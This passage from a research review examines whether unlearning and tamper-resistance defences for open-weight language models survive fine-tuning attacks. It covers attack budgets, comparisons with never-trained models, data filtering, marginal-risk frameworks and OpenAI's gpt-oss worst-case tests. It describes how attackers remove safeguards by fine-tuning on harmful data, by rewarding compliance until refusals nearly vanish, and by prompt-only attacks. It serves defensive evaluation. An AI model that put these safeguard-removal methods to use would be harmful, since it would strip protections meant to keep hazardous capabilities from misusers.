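The experiments applied six of these defences to four models with seven or eight billion weights. The attack trained each model on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs for 3,375 steps, at three learning rates. An automated judge scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1. Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.372 across the 72 defended runs. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528. In most runs the rise came within the first 1,125 steps, a third of the attack's length, as it did in the undefended model.

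One defence, VAA, did withstand the attack on one model. Harmfulness never went above 0.069, but the defence had already lowered the model's score on tests of general ability to 0.425 before the attack, compared with 0.664 for the undefended model. On another model, the attack on VAA raised harmfulness to 0.241 but reduced general ability from 0.455 to 0.255, leaving the attacker with a harmful but much less useful model. A pass mark therefore has to specify how much general ability the attacker must preserve. Each run used a single random seed and the same harmful data, so the exact figures could shift.

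Changing the type of attack does similar damage. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the harmful data, the fine-tuning method and the starting weights, one at a time. They tested four defences, mainly on image generators and image classifiers, with some results on language models. In many cases the defended model relearned the harmful ability nearly as well as an undefended one. The plateau method of Nguyen and colleagues had a clear effect across the learning rates and training lengths tested, but it only slowed harmful fine-tuning, and stronger resistance came with lower general performance.

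### What a budget should count

Any particular bar is somewhat arbitrary. Tamirisa and colleagues gave 500 steps as an example of a reasonable limit, but 400 or 5,000 would have been about as easy to defend. The larger problem is that the number of steps is a poor measure of the resources an attack uses.

O'Brien and colleagues ask whether their own result, resistance to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, is enough, and answer that it isn't very much in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the hardware, code and expertise to run more, and a few thousand extra steps cost very little.

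Their attack's 17 hours on two processors allow a rough estimate. At $3 per processor-hour, the bill is about $100, or one cent per step. The total cost of an attack with k steps is then roughly

c(a) = F + m · k

where m is the price of one step and F covers everything the attacker needs before the first step, such as skills, working code and suitable text. Suppose F is $5,000 and m is one cent. An attack of 100 steps costs $5,001 and one of 10,000 steps costs $5,100. A defence that multiplies the number of steps by a hundred has raised the attacker's bill by 2%.

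Failed attempts don't change this cost much. An attacker who tried all five learning rates from the February comparison, and ran each to the limit, would take 2,550 steps, which would cost about $25 at one cent per step.

Counting tokens is a modest improvement on counting steps, because an attacker who doubles the batch size can get through the same text in half as many steps. But a token count can either include repeated text or cover only distinct text. O'Brien and colleagues went through their hazardous text twice, so their 305 million tokens contain only about half that amount of distinct text. The total determines the attacker's computing cost, and the amount of distinct text determines how much material the attacker has to find.

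O'Brien and colleagues suggest that high-quality data could become the main obstacle for attackers. They note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and infer that collecting good fine-tuning data might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble.

The $200,000 figure is weak evidence for this, though. It covers both the test questions, which experts had to write, and the fine-tuning text, much of which is existing biology papers. An attacker needs the text but may not need the questions. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort spent on a hazardous dataset relates to its effect in fine-tuning, and Casper and colleagues leave open whether data is a meaningful bottleneck.

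Whether an attacker will struggle to get the necessary data probably depends on how well the unlearning worked. If the knowledge is still in the weights, easily obtained text on a related subject can revive it, as in the Harry Potter experiment by Hu and colleagues. The attacker has to gather the dangerous details only if the model no longer contains them.

Some attacks take no training steps. With such attacks, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, raised the success rate of harmful requests against models with fine-tuning defences from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. A bar that counts only training steps would count these attacks as using none of the attacker's budget, or more likely leave them out of the test.

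### Deriving the budget from a named attacker

The best way to answer the charge of arbitrariness is to derive the budget from a specific attacker. Suppose the developer wants to stop a lone graduate student with $10,000, three months, ordinary programming skills and access to published papers. The money and time set the limit B, and the skills and available text determine which attacks belong in A. The developer can then claim that no such person will bring the model to 60% on a given test while keeping its general ability within five points of the original.

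Choosing the graduate student as the attacker is still a judgement, but it is about threats, which police forces and biosecurity experts know something about. Nobody has an informed opinion on whether society can tolerate a model whose unlearning lasts 700 gradient steps. Naming the attacker also shows the limits of the claim. The SpecDef group says a large training bill wouldn't stop a state, so a developer who names a state as the attacker can't at present meet the bar with these methods.

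A serious difficulty is that attackers share their work. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Once one capable person has restored a model and posted it online, everybody else only has to download it. The relevant budget is then that of the most capable person willing to publish the result, who may be far better equipped than the graduate student. It is hard to say how much this matters for weapons knowledge. Plenty of people enjoy removing refusals, but presumably fewer would gather hazardous biology text at some expense and then give the results away.

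A pass means only that the testers found no attack within the budget, and other testers can quickly find one, as happened with TAR. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends theoretical guarantees where possible, such as a lower bound on the number of examples needed to undo a defence, as well as attacks designed with full knowledge of the defence. Without such a bound, it would make sense to give the testers several times the named attacker's budget. The larger budget would also allow for cheaper computing and better fine-tuning methods in the future, since the released weights stay as they are. Few developers do anything like this. Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports of frontier open-weight models and found only one, for OpenAI's gpt-oss, that described adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

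A fixed bar can also demand more than unlearning could deliver. In the February comparison, the filtered model would also have failed a 500-step bar, although its developers had removed the hazardous text before training. Supporters of the fixed bar can accept this, because a developer shouldn't justify releasing a model by its lack of hazardous knowledge if an attacker can teach it that knowledge within the budget. But a model can fail because the unlearning method is poor or because the subject is easy to teach, and the result doesn't show which. The developer therefore can't tell whether to look for a better method or give up on releasing the weights.

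## Comparison with a model never trained on the material

A developer whose model fails a fixed bar can find out why by running the same attack on a model that was never trained on the hazardous material. If the attack succeeds just as quickly on that model, the subject is easy to teach and a better unlearning method won't help. If it takes ten times as long, the unlearned model probably still contains something useful to the attacker. The standard C(θ) ≥ ρ · C(θ_ref) uses this comparison as the pass criterion. It comes from privacy work, where the goal from the start was to match the never-trained model.

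### Deleting a person's data

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) traces machine unlearning to a 2015 paper by Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang. Privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR give people the right to have a company delete their data. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, take these laws to cover anything derived from the data, which would include a model trained on it. Retraining the model without the deleted data for every request would cost too much, so researchers look for cheaper methods. They judge these methods against the model that retraining would have produced, which Chundawat and colleagues call the "gold model".

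No cheaper method can reproduce the gold model exactly, because there isn't just one. Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order, so two retraining runs end with different weights. The usual definition therefore compares probabilities. Let D be the training data and F the part to forget. Unlearning is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from retraining if, for every set T of possible weights,

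Pr[Unlearn(Train(D)) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Train(D without F) ∈ T] + δ

and if the same inequality holds with the two probabilities swapped. In words, no property of the weights is much more likely, or much less likely, after unlearning than after retraining. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small extra margin. If both are zero, the two distributions are identical. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, something true of 10% of retrained models is true of at most 11.2% of unlearned ones. (The form comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a published result can reveal about one person.)

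This definition would settle the question of relearning attacks, because T can be any set of weights. Let T be all the weights that an attacker with budget B can restore. Then

Pr[C(θ) ≤ B] ≤ e^ε · Pr[C(θ_ref) ≤ B] + δ

If that attacker succeeds against 1% of never-trained models, it succeeds against at most 1.2% of unlearned models. The bound holds for every budget and every family of attacks, including attacks nobody has invented yet, which no amount of testing could establish.

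It is hard to prove that an unlearning method meets the definition. Chundawat and colleagues note that the methods with guarantees are designed for convex problems, in which the loss is shaped like a single bowl. The loss of a neural network is far more irregular. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that most unlearning methods for deep networks come with no guarantee, so researchers have to estimate by experiment how close each method gets to retraining.

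Many of these experiments compare only outputs. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) scores each method by its average distance from the retrained model on several measures, including accuracy and how well an outsider can guess which examples were in the training data. In a test where the model had to forget 1% of its data, the original model got all of those examples right, while the retrained model got 94.2% right, about the same as on examples that neither model had seen. Good unlearning should therefore lower the score to about 94%, but no lower. One method lowered it to 73.6% and also lost about a quarter of its accuracy on the data it was supposed to keep. Its average gap from the retrained model was 17.6 points, compared with 3.9 for the original model.

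### Relearning time as a ratio

Chundawat and colleagues added a measure that looks beyond the outputs, the *Anamnesis Index* (from the Greek for recollection):

AIN = r(θ) / r(θ_ref)

r is the number of training steps a model needs before its accuracy on the forgotten data comes within α% of the original model's. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) explains the margin by noting that waiting for the full original accuracy can give a misleading count. If the unlearned model recovers in 40 steps and the retrained one in 400, the index is 40/400 = 0.1. Values near 1 indicate effective unlearning, and values far below 1 suggest that information remains.

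The index is the ratio from the comparison with a never-trained model, calculated for a single attack. The worst-case version uses whichever attack needs the fewest resources on each model, which may be a different attack for each.

For data deletion, an index far above 1 is also a bad sign, because a model that relearns unusually slowly can be distinguished from a retrained one. For hazardous knowledge, it is not a problem if the unlearned model resists relearning for longer than the never-trained one, so the standard has only a lower limit, ρ.

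### The case for using it on hazardous knowledge

Unlearning can remove at most what training on the material added, so the best it can do is match a model never trained on the material, which knows only what it can work out from its other knowledge. A developer can make a model harder to train on the material than a never-trained model, as the SpecDef lock does by raising curvature, but such a lock would work just as well on a model that had never been trained on any biology. The lock is therefore a separate safeguard, and it makes sense to test it separately.

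O'Brien and colleagues tested whether teaching models false information would work better than just leaving hazardous biology papers out of training. They had another language model rewrite the papers with wrong facts, and mixed the results into the last stage of training. Fine-tuning attacks became slightly slower on multiple-choice questions, but the false papers often raised the models' scores on the other tests. The researchers found no compelling evidence that adding false papers worked better than leaving the originals out. They suspect that text resembling biology was enough to help the models guess.

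The comparison also subtracts what a model learns from the attacker's own data. Any model trained on 300 million tokens of biology will learn some biology. Suppose an attack raises an unlearned model from 30% to 58% on a forget test, and the same attack raises a never-trained model from 28% to 52%. The attacker's data alone accounts for 24 points, so only the remaining 4 points of the unlearned model's gain could come from residual knowledge. Siddiqui and colleagues include this comparison in their definition of tamper resistance, which says that after the same fine-tuning, an unlearned model shouldn't do better on the forgotten examples than a retrained model does.

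The never-trained comparison is also fairer to the unlearning method, because the developer can't control how hard virology is to learn. It sets a target that retraining without the material is known to reach.

The ratio doesn't escape the problem of units, though. Take the cost model from the fixed bar, with $5,000 of preparation and one cent per step. An unlearned model that falls in 100 steps costs $5,001 to restore, and a never-trained model that falls in 10,000 steps costs $5,100. Counted in steps, the ratio is 0.01 and the unlearning has failed badly. Counted in dollars, it is 0.98 and the unlearning has passed. Steps are the better unit here, because the aim is to detect residual knowledge and the fixed costs drown it out. (Residual knowledge could lower the fixed costs too, if it lets the attacker make do with text that is easier to find.)

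### Identical outputs, different weights

Many unlearning methods train a model to produce the right outputs, and the best they could achieve is to match the outputs of a model never trained on the material. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether matching those outputs would make unlearning robust. They used models small enough to train from scratch, so they could also train one without the material, which they call the oracle.

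In the language experiment, Korean represented the hazardous knowledge. The original model had 100 million weights and was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. The oracle had the same design but was trained only on the English. An arithmetic experiment used models with 300 million weights and aimed to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

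Lee and colleagues then trained two students to imitate the oracle. One started from the original model's weights, with everything it had learned about Korean, and the other started from random weights. Both learned to match the oracle's next-token probabilities on English and Korean text. The *KL divergence* between each student's probabilities and the oracle's, which is zero when the two agree, fell close to zero. Both students now behaved almost exactly like a model that had never read Korean.

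The group then ran a relearning attack, fine-tuning on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens. They ran the attack at ten learning rates and, at each checkpoint, recorded the result from the rate that worked best for the attacker. The student that started from the original weights learned Korean quickly, while the student that started from random weights learned it at about the same pace as the oracle. The arithmetic models showed the same pattern.

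The two students had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the difference must come from their starting weights. A test that compared their outputs on ordinary text would have passed both. This also matters for the privacy definition, because its guarantee against relearning requires the weights to be close, and researchers often check only the outputs.

### Damaging the weights and repairing them

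In practice, a developer has no oracle model to imitate. Lee and colleagues therefore used ordinary unlearning methods to make a teacher that only behaves as if it lacked the knowledge, then distilled it into a randomly initialized student. The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and in some cases their learning curves came close to that of a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

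The result depends on the teacher. The arithmetic student improved less when its teacher had been unlearned with RMU. That teacher had kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best method's teacher.

The advantage over filtering is that far fewer documents need labels. Filtering requires classifying every document in the pretraining data, whereas the unlearning step needed labels for less than 0.01% of the data, and the student could learn from the rest without labels.

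Distilling into an empty network costs about as much as training a model, so the group looked for something in between. Their method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them:

θ_start = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a network. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weights to replace, and β sets the strength of the noise. At α = 0 the weights stay the same, and at α = β = 1 they are replaced entirely with noise. The damaged model then learns from the undamaged one until it regains at least 95% of its performance on the retained tasks or has gone through the pretraining data once.

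Damaging the weights more made the unlearning more robust but took more compute to repair. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in proportion to compute, with a visible gain even at α = 0.2. For arithmetic, there was little gain until α reached 0.55. The strength of the noise mattered much less than the share of the weights it replaced. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute that retraining took.

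That saving doesn't count the compute used to train the original model. Training on everything and then running UNDO takes 160–180% of the compute needed to train a filtered model, so a developer who knows beforehand what to leave out would use less compute by filtering. UNDO makes sense for a developer who discovers the dangerous ability afterwards, or who can't afford to label the whole dataset.

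The evidence from a realistic model is weaker. Lee and colleagues also applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, with α = 0.25, and attacked it in seven ways. It resisted relearning on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP better than unlearning alone did. But its score on MMLU, the general exam, was 4.88% lower on average, and other robust methods had a similar trade-off between resistance and MMLU score. The group attributes this to too little repair, because they distilled on text equal to 0.015% of Gemma's original training data, compared with 20–35% in the small experiments. They also had no Gemma trained on filtered data for comparison, so the experiment can't show how close UNDO came to the never-trained rate.

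*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) starts from a similar idea. Its method repeatedly blends the model's weights with random ones until the distribution of the model's weights resembles that of an untrained network.

### Forgotten images that return on their own

Siddiqui and colleagues ran a test of residual knowledge that is easier to interpret than any with language models. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, and then had it forget 500 pictures of aeroplanes. They chose *atypical* pictures, which a model tends to get wrong unless it has trained on them. A model retrained without typical or randomly chosen pictures still classifies nearly all of them correctly, so an attack would have nothing to recover.

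The model retrained without the 500 pictures got slightly under half of them right. Several unlearning methods brought the original model down to about the same level, so they had worked by the usual measure. The group then fine-tuned every model on only the remaining pictures. Afterward, the retrained model still got about 50% of the 500 right, while models treated with several popular methods got nearly 100%.

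A fixed bar would have shown only that the attack succeeded, while the comparison with the retrained model also shows why. The same fine-tuning taught the retrained model nothing about the missing aeroplanes, so the unlearned models must have retained that information. Recovery was somewhat weaker when the group fine-tuned on new pictures instead of ones from the original training data, which suggests that familiar data helps to bring back the rest.

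TAR, which trains against simulated attackers, added no resistance in this setting when the group applied it on top of other unlearning methods.

The distance a method had moved the weights from the original model did predict resistance, and the methods that failed had barely moved them. The group also averaged the weights of the original and unlearned models in varying proportions and measured the accuracy of each mixture. For the vulnerable methods, accuracy stayed high at every proportion, as if the two models lay in the same low-loss region. When the group mixed the original model with the retrained one, accuracy collapsed at intermediate proportions.

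This suggested simple defences. One adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retained data, much like UNDO without a teacher. Another directly rewards the model for moving away from its original weights. Both were considerably harder to reverse than earlier methods, but the most resistant models also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures. The finding is a little at odds with the SpecDef group's conclusion that putting distance between the weights and a good solution hadn't worked as a defence in language models. Distance from the original weights is a different quantity, though, and it may also be easier to move a small image classifier's weights without ruining the model.

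The group chose images because they make perfect forgetting easy to define. The forget set is a list of pictures, and a model retrained without them has forgotten them perfectly by definition. Bioweapons knowledge has no such list, and a language model can work out some facts from others. The experiment therefore shows convincingly that knowledge can survive unlearning and return without being taught again, but it is less useful for interpreting a small gap between a language model and its reference model.

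### Filtering the material out before training

A language model never trained on the material has to be built deliberately, and O'Brien and colleagues made the largest serious attempt to do so. Their filter first flags every training document that contains at least two key terms from a list that a language model extracted from 24,453 hazardous biology documents. This stage flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main pretraining set. A small classifier can then restore the flagged documents it judges harmless. Running the filter took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

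The *strong filter* deletes everything flagged. The *weak filter* does the same in the main phase of pretraining, but uses the classifier in a shorter final phase with more specialist text. All models trained on the same number of tokens, so filtering did not reduce the amount of training text.

The table gives scores before any attack. The multiple-choice column uses the 868-question subset of WMDP-Bio. In the answer-only test, the tester doesn't show the model the four options together, but compares the probability the model assigns to each one. Guessing gives 25% on both tests. The last column averages four general benchmarks.

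| Model | Multiple choice | Answer-only | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |

The filtered models score about at chance on the answer-only test and lose little or no general ability. They still score around 35% on the multiple-choice test, presumably because a model can eliminate some wrong options without knowing the subject. A model that had never seen the hazardous text would therefore fail a standard that required unlearned models to fall to 25% on that test.

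The group also checked that the filtered models weren't just bad at multiple-choice tests. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions on other subjects. Both gained about two points on the biology test, so the gap between them remained.

O'Brien and colleagues then ran their 10,000-step attack with hazardous biology papers four times. Two runs adjusted all the weights, and two trained only a small add-on. For comparison, they also attacked the unfiltered model after *circuit breaking*, which trains a model to scramble its activations on hazardous text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as many steps as models with safeguards like circuit breaking, which earlier studies had undone within a few hundred steps. The filtered models were the most resistant in every tampering test except an attack on the activations,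 which was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions.

A second experiment used the same settings but replaced the hazardous papers with ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models' biology scores didn't change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. This matches the image result, now in a language model of realistic size, since Wikipedia text on other subjects could hardly have taught the circuit-broken model what it went on to answer. Circuit breaking fails the never-trained standard in both experiments.

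In one set of experiments, adding circuit breaking to models trained on filtered data made them more resistant to attacks through the prompt and through the activations than filtering alone did. Against fine-tuning, the gain was slight at best. A never-trained model therefore marks the limit of what removal can do, but a developer who adds other safeguards can exceed its robustness against some attacks.

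The filtered models may still know some of the material if the filter missed any of it. They are a demanding reference only if they are slow to learn the material, and Rosati and colleagues disputed in October 2026 that they are. Training such a reference for a frontier model would also be very expensive.

Filtering also does little to prevent some kinds of behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models with 1.7 billion weights, including one trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed. This model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests than one trained on unfiltered data, and it was much easier to subvert with a few examples in the prompt. They argue that facts are precise and come from a small part of the training data, whereas being rude or compliant requires no particular information. If they are right, comparison with a never-trained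 model is a strict test for weapons knowledge but a lax one for toxicity or obedience, which such a model can learn almost at once.

### Whether robust removal can be cheap

Bruce Lee, who led the distillation work, has since argued that unlearning may never reach the never-trained standard with little compute. Training finds weights that are useful for prediction, and the same weights support many abilities. Removing one ability properly means rebuilding much of the structure that supports it, and the compute required grows with how much has to change. Most unlearning methods leave that structure in place and disrupt the link between question and answer, so a little fine-tuning is enough to restore it.

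Lee therefore suspects that no method applied after training will be robust while using little compute. A developer who needs robustness can keep the material out of the training data, or damage the weights enough and then repair them. Lee regards the damage as necessary but not sufficient, so the developer still has to attack the repaired model to check whether the knowledge is gone.

The experiments are consistent with this account but don't prove it. A long run of failed methods is decent evidence that the problem is hard, but it doesn't rule out that an untried method could work. The defences of Siddiqui and colleagues are a partial exception. They already resisted relearning better than the alternatives after a single pass through the data, when the original training had taken 300 passes. However, they reduced accuracy somewhat, and the model was tiny compared with language models, so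 it is unclear how encouraging this result is.

A developer could also prepare for removal in advance. *Gradient routing*, for example, confines what a model learns about a chosen topic to a designated part of the network, which the developer can later delete. Lee finds the method promising, but the developer must decide before training what to remove.

The extra cost of distillation may be small for one common kind of release, because developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. If they unlearn the hazardous material in the large model first, the small model starts from fresh weights and learns only from the unlearned model's outputs.

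## Comparison with getting the knowledge from another source

Suppose an unlearned model exactly matches one that was never trained on the hazardous knowledge, so that restoring the knowledge takes as much work as teaching it from scratch. An attacker can still download a different model that has the knowledge, or read the papers it came from, and the unlearning would then protect nobody. The outside comparison, C(θ) ≥ C_out, therefore requires that recovering the knowledge from the released model take at least as much work as getting it elsewhere.

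### The difference a release makes

The argument for this standard is that a developer chooses between publishing the weights and keeping them, so the harm that depends on its choice is how much more harm results from publishing. If a search engine, a university library and several downloadable models already provide the same help, that difference is close to zero. Similarly, a street map helps burglars find banks, but nobody asks mapmakers to leave banks out, because burglars can find them anyway.

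Unlearning methods such as CUT and UNDO also remove some harmless knowledge from the model. A developer can justify this loss if unlearning keeps a weapon out of someone's hands. If the attacker simply switches to another model, students and doctors lose a useful tool without anyone becoming safer. The never-trained comparison doesn't account for this, because it depends only on how the developer trained its own model. A fixed bar accounts for it only if whoever chooses B happens to consider what attackers could get elsewhere.

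### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this argument into a procedure. They define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. To assess it, an analyst works through six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
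2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete, including one on biosecurity. An open model can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but the internet can too, so showing that the model knows something doesn't establish marginal risk. They cite two early studies in which access to a language model gave no significant advantage over the internet for planning a biological attack. They also suggest that information may not be the main thing attackers lack.

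The procedure doesn't always favour release. They judged the marginal risk low, as of early 2024, for software that finds security holes automatically, because defenders could use the same tools. But they judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because although photo editing had long made such images possible, an open model fine-tuned on a particular person lets people with no skill produce them in quantity.

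How much risk an open release adds depends on the baseline, which could be a world with only web search or the same model behind a company's interface. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the closed version is safe, since users get around its safeguards too. They also say that their framework isn't enough to decide on a release, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

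### The substitution ceiling

An attacker who wants a particular ability takes the cheapest route to it. Once the developer has released a model with weights θ, the attacker's actual cost is

C_attacker = min { C(θ), C_out }

This can never exceed C_out, however good the unlearning is. Let the best alternative cost $6,000. If better unlearning raises the model's recovery cost from $2,000 to $6,000, the attacker has to pay $4,000 more. If it then raises the cost from $6,000 to $50,000, the attacker ignores the model and still pays $6,000. (Training from scratch is one of the alternatives, but another public model is usually far cheaper.)

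The ceiling can be too low for the test to be informative. For example, several relearning experiments use a target of 60% on WMDP-Bio. The original Zephyr-7B scores higher than that, and anyone can download it, so C_out for that target is only the effort of a download. Every model therefore passes, including one that never went through unlearning. Experiments with this target are still useful for comparing unlearning methods, but they provide little evidence about whether a real release would make anybody more dangerous.

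The outside comparison therefore establishes only whether unlearning was needed. Supporters can accept that, since safety was the point.

The ceiling also depends on which ability the attacker needs. Many public models can recite facts about viruses, so C_out for that is low. If the attacker needs a model that can also plan a long series of experiments and notice what went wrong, there may be no public substitute, and C_out could be very high. Unlearning is therefore most useful in the most capable open model available, and much less useful in one that trails the others.

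Comparison with outside sources creates a further problem when several developers rely on it at once. Suppose two companies are each about to release a model whose unlearned ability an attacker could restore for $500, and the next cheapest route costs $6,000. Each company can correctly say that hardening its own model would be pointless while the other model is available. But if both hardened their models, the attacker's cost would rise to $6,000. Such cooperation can only protect abilities that no public model has yet, because nobody can recall the models already released.

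### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI applied the comparison in August 2025, when it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions about the larger model. The first is whether an adversary could fine-tune it to reach "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking, which sets a fixed threshold and specifies the attacker. The second is whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology, which requires a comparison with other open models.

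In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make an open-weight model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker who has machine-learning expertise, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. This attacker is far stronger than those in most unlearning papers.

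The researchers trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it text to imitate. Rewarding compliance with unsafe requests brought the refusal rate close to zero without damaging the model's general ability. For biology, they then trained the model to research questions with a web browser. The training material included the WMDP biology and chemistry questions, and laboratory protocols into which OpenAI's closed model o3 had inserted mistakes for gpt-oss to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

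"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" compared a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with o3. The biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent the most an attacker could get out of a closed model by jailbreaking it.

For the absolute standard, OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, which it had already judged to be below its High capability threshold. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge but scored lower on the other three main biology tests. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. In hacking, every version of gpt-oss matched or trailed o3, and no model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was also below High.

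The second comparison was closer. The fine-tuned model was about level with Kimi K2 on practical knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek on protocol errors, and clearly ahead of all three on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting. In separate tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, it averaged about three to five points more than DeepSeek with a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but wouldn't significantly advance the frontier.

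OpenAI's researchers didn't fine-tune the rival models because they lacked the capacity to do so for each one. This makes their conclusion safer, since similar training would presumably have improved the rivals and narrowed the gap. But benchmark scores leave out the cost of using a model, which the researchers acknowledge could also matter. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. If a rival with the same scores needs several such processors, gpt-oss-120b is cheaper for an attacker to run.

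The study also shows that a model can pass the outside comparison without effective removal. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Even so, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data OpenAI hadn't reduced in this way. The filtering apparently removed little of the ability that these tests measure. gpt-oss still passed the outside comparison because other public models were nearly as good.

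Outsiders can check how gpt-oss compares with its rivals much more easily than whether it reached High capability. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR asked for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds internally in advance, but it didn't share them or the reasoning behind them, so nobody outside the company can say how close gpt-oss came to them. Anyone can download gpt-oss and its rivals and repeat the comparison between them.

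OpenAI's definition of High also combines elements of both tests. A model reaches High in biology by giving novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift" towards creating known biological threats, meaning uplift compared with what they could do without the model. The threshold is fixed, but setting it required considering the alternatives to the model.

### What the November 2026 framework requires

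The framework by Tse and colleagues, from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, also combines comparison with fixed limits. Under it, developers should compare a model with existing tools and proprietary models before release, and simulate tampering to find out what a well-resourced group could extract from the weights. Danger thresholds should be lower for open models than for closed ones, because a developer can't monitor how people use an open model.

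How much scrutiny a model needs depends on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation, an independent audit and continued monitoring. A model that equals them needs standard evaluations, and one well below them needs only lighter checks.

The closed frontier is a questionable baseline. A company can monitor its closed model for misuse and shut down accounts, so that model isn't a full substitute for one that an attacker can modify in private. An open model that only matches the closed frontier could still be far ahead of everything else an attacker can download, which would make its marginal risk large.

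A model well below the frontier can still be dangerous if the frontier is high enough. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by six to twelve months. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High capability in biology. If the estimates are right, open models would have reached a similar level by about mid-2026, while still trailing the frontier by up to a year.

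The framework deals with this partly through its release zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should release the model in stages or to approved users. In the red zone, where the model crosses a fixed limit, such as one on help with biological weapons, the developer should suspend the release. Tse and colleagues cite Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. In August 2026, selected security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

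### What novices manage without a model

C_out includes the time and effort of a person who has no model, which is hard to estimate without an experiment. Two randomised trials published in February 2026 provide some direct evidence.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They had up to eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, to work in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no instructor and no protocols. A random half could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The rest could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

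Five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6%) completed the core sequence, compared with four of the 77 who also had models (5.2%). The models seemed to help with growing cells, where 68.8% of people succeeded with them and 55.3% without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. The models helped less with assembling DNA, because they often gave wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

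These results give a rough idea of C_out in hours. The sessions add up to 156 hours. Over half of the novices using only the internet learned to grow cells in that time, so C_out for that skill is under 156 hours for a typical novice. More than nine in ten didn't complete the core sequence, so C_out for the sequence is above 156 hours, but the trial doesn't show how far above. The same is true of the group with models.

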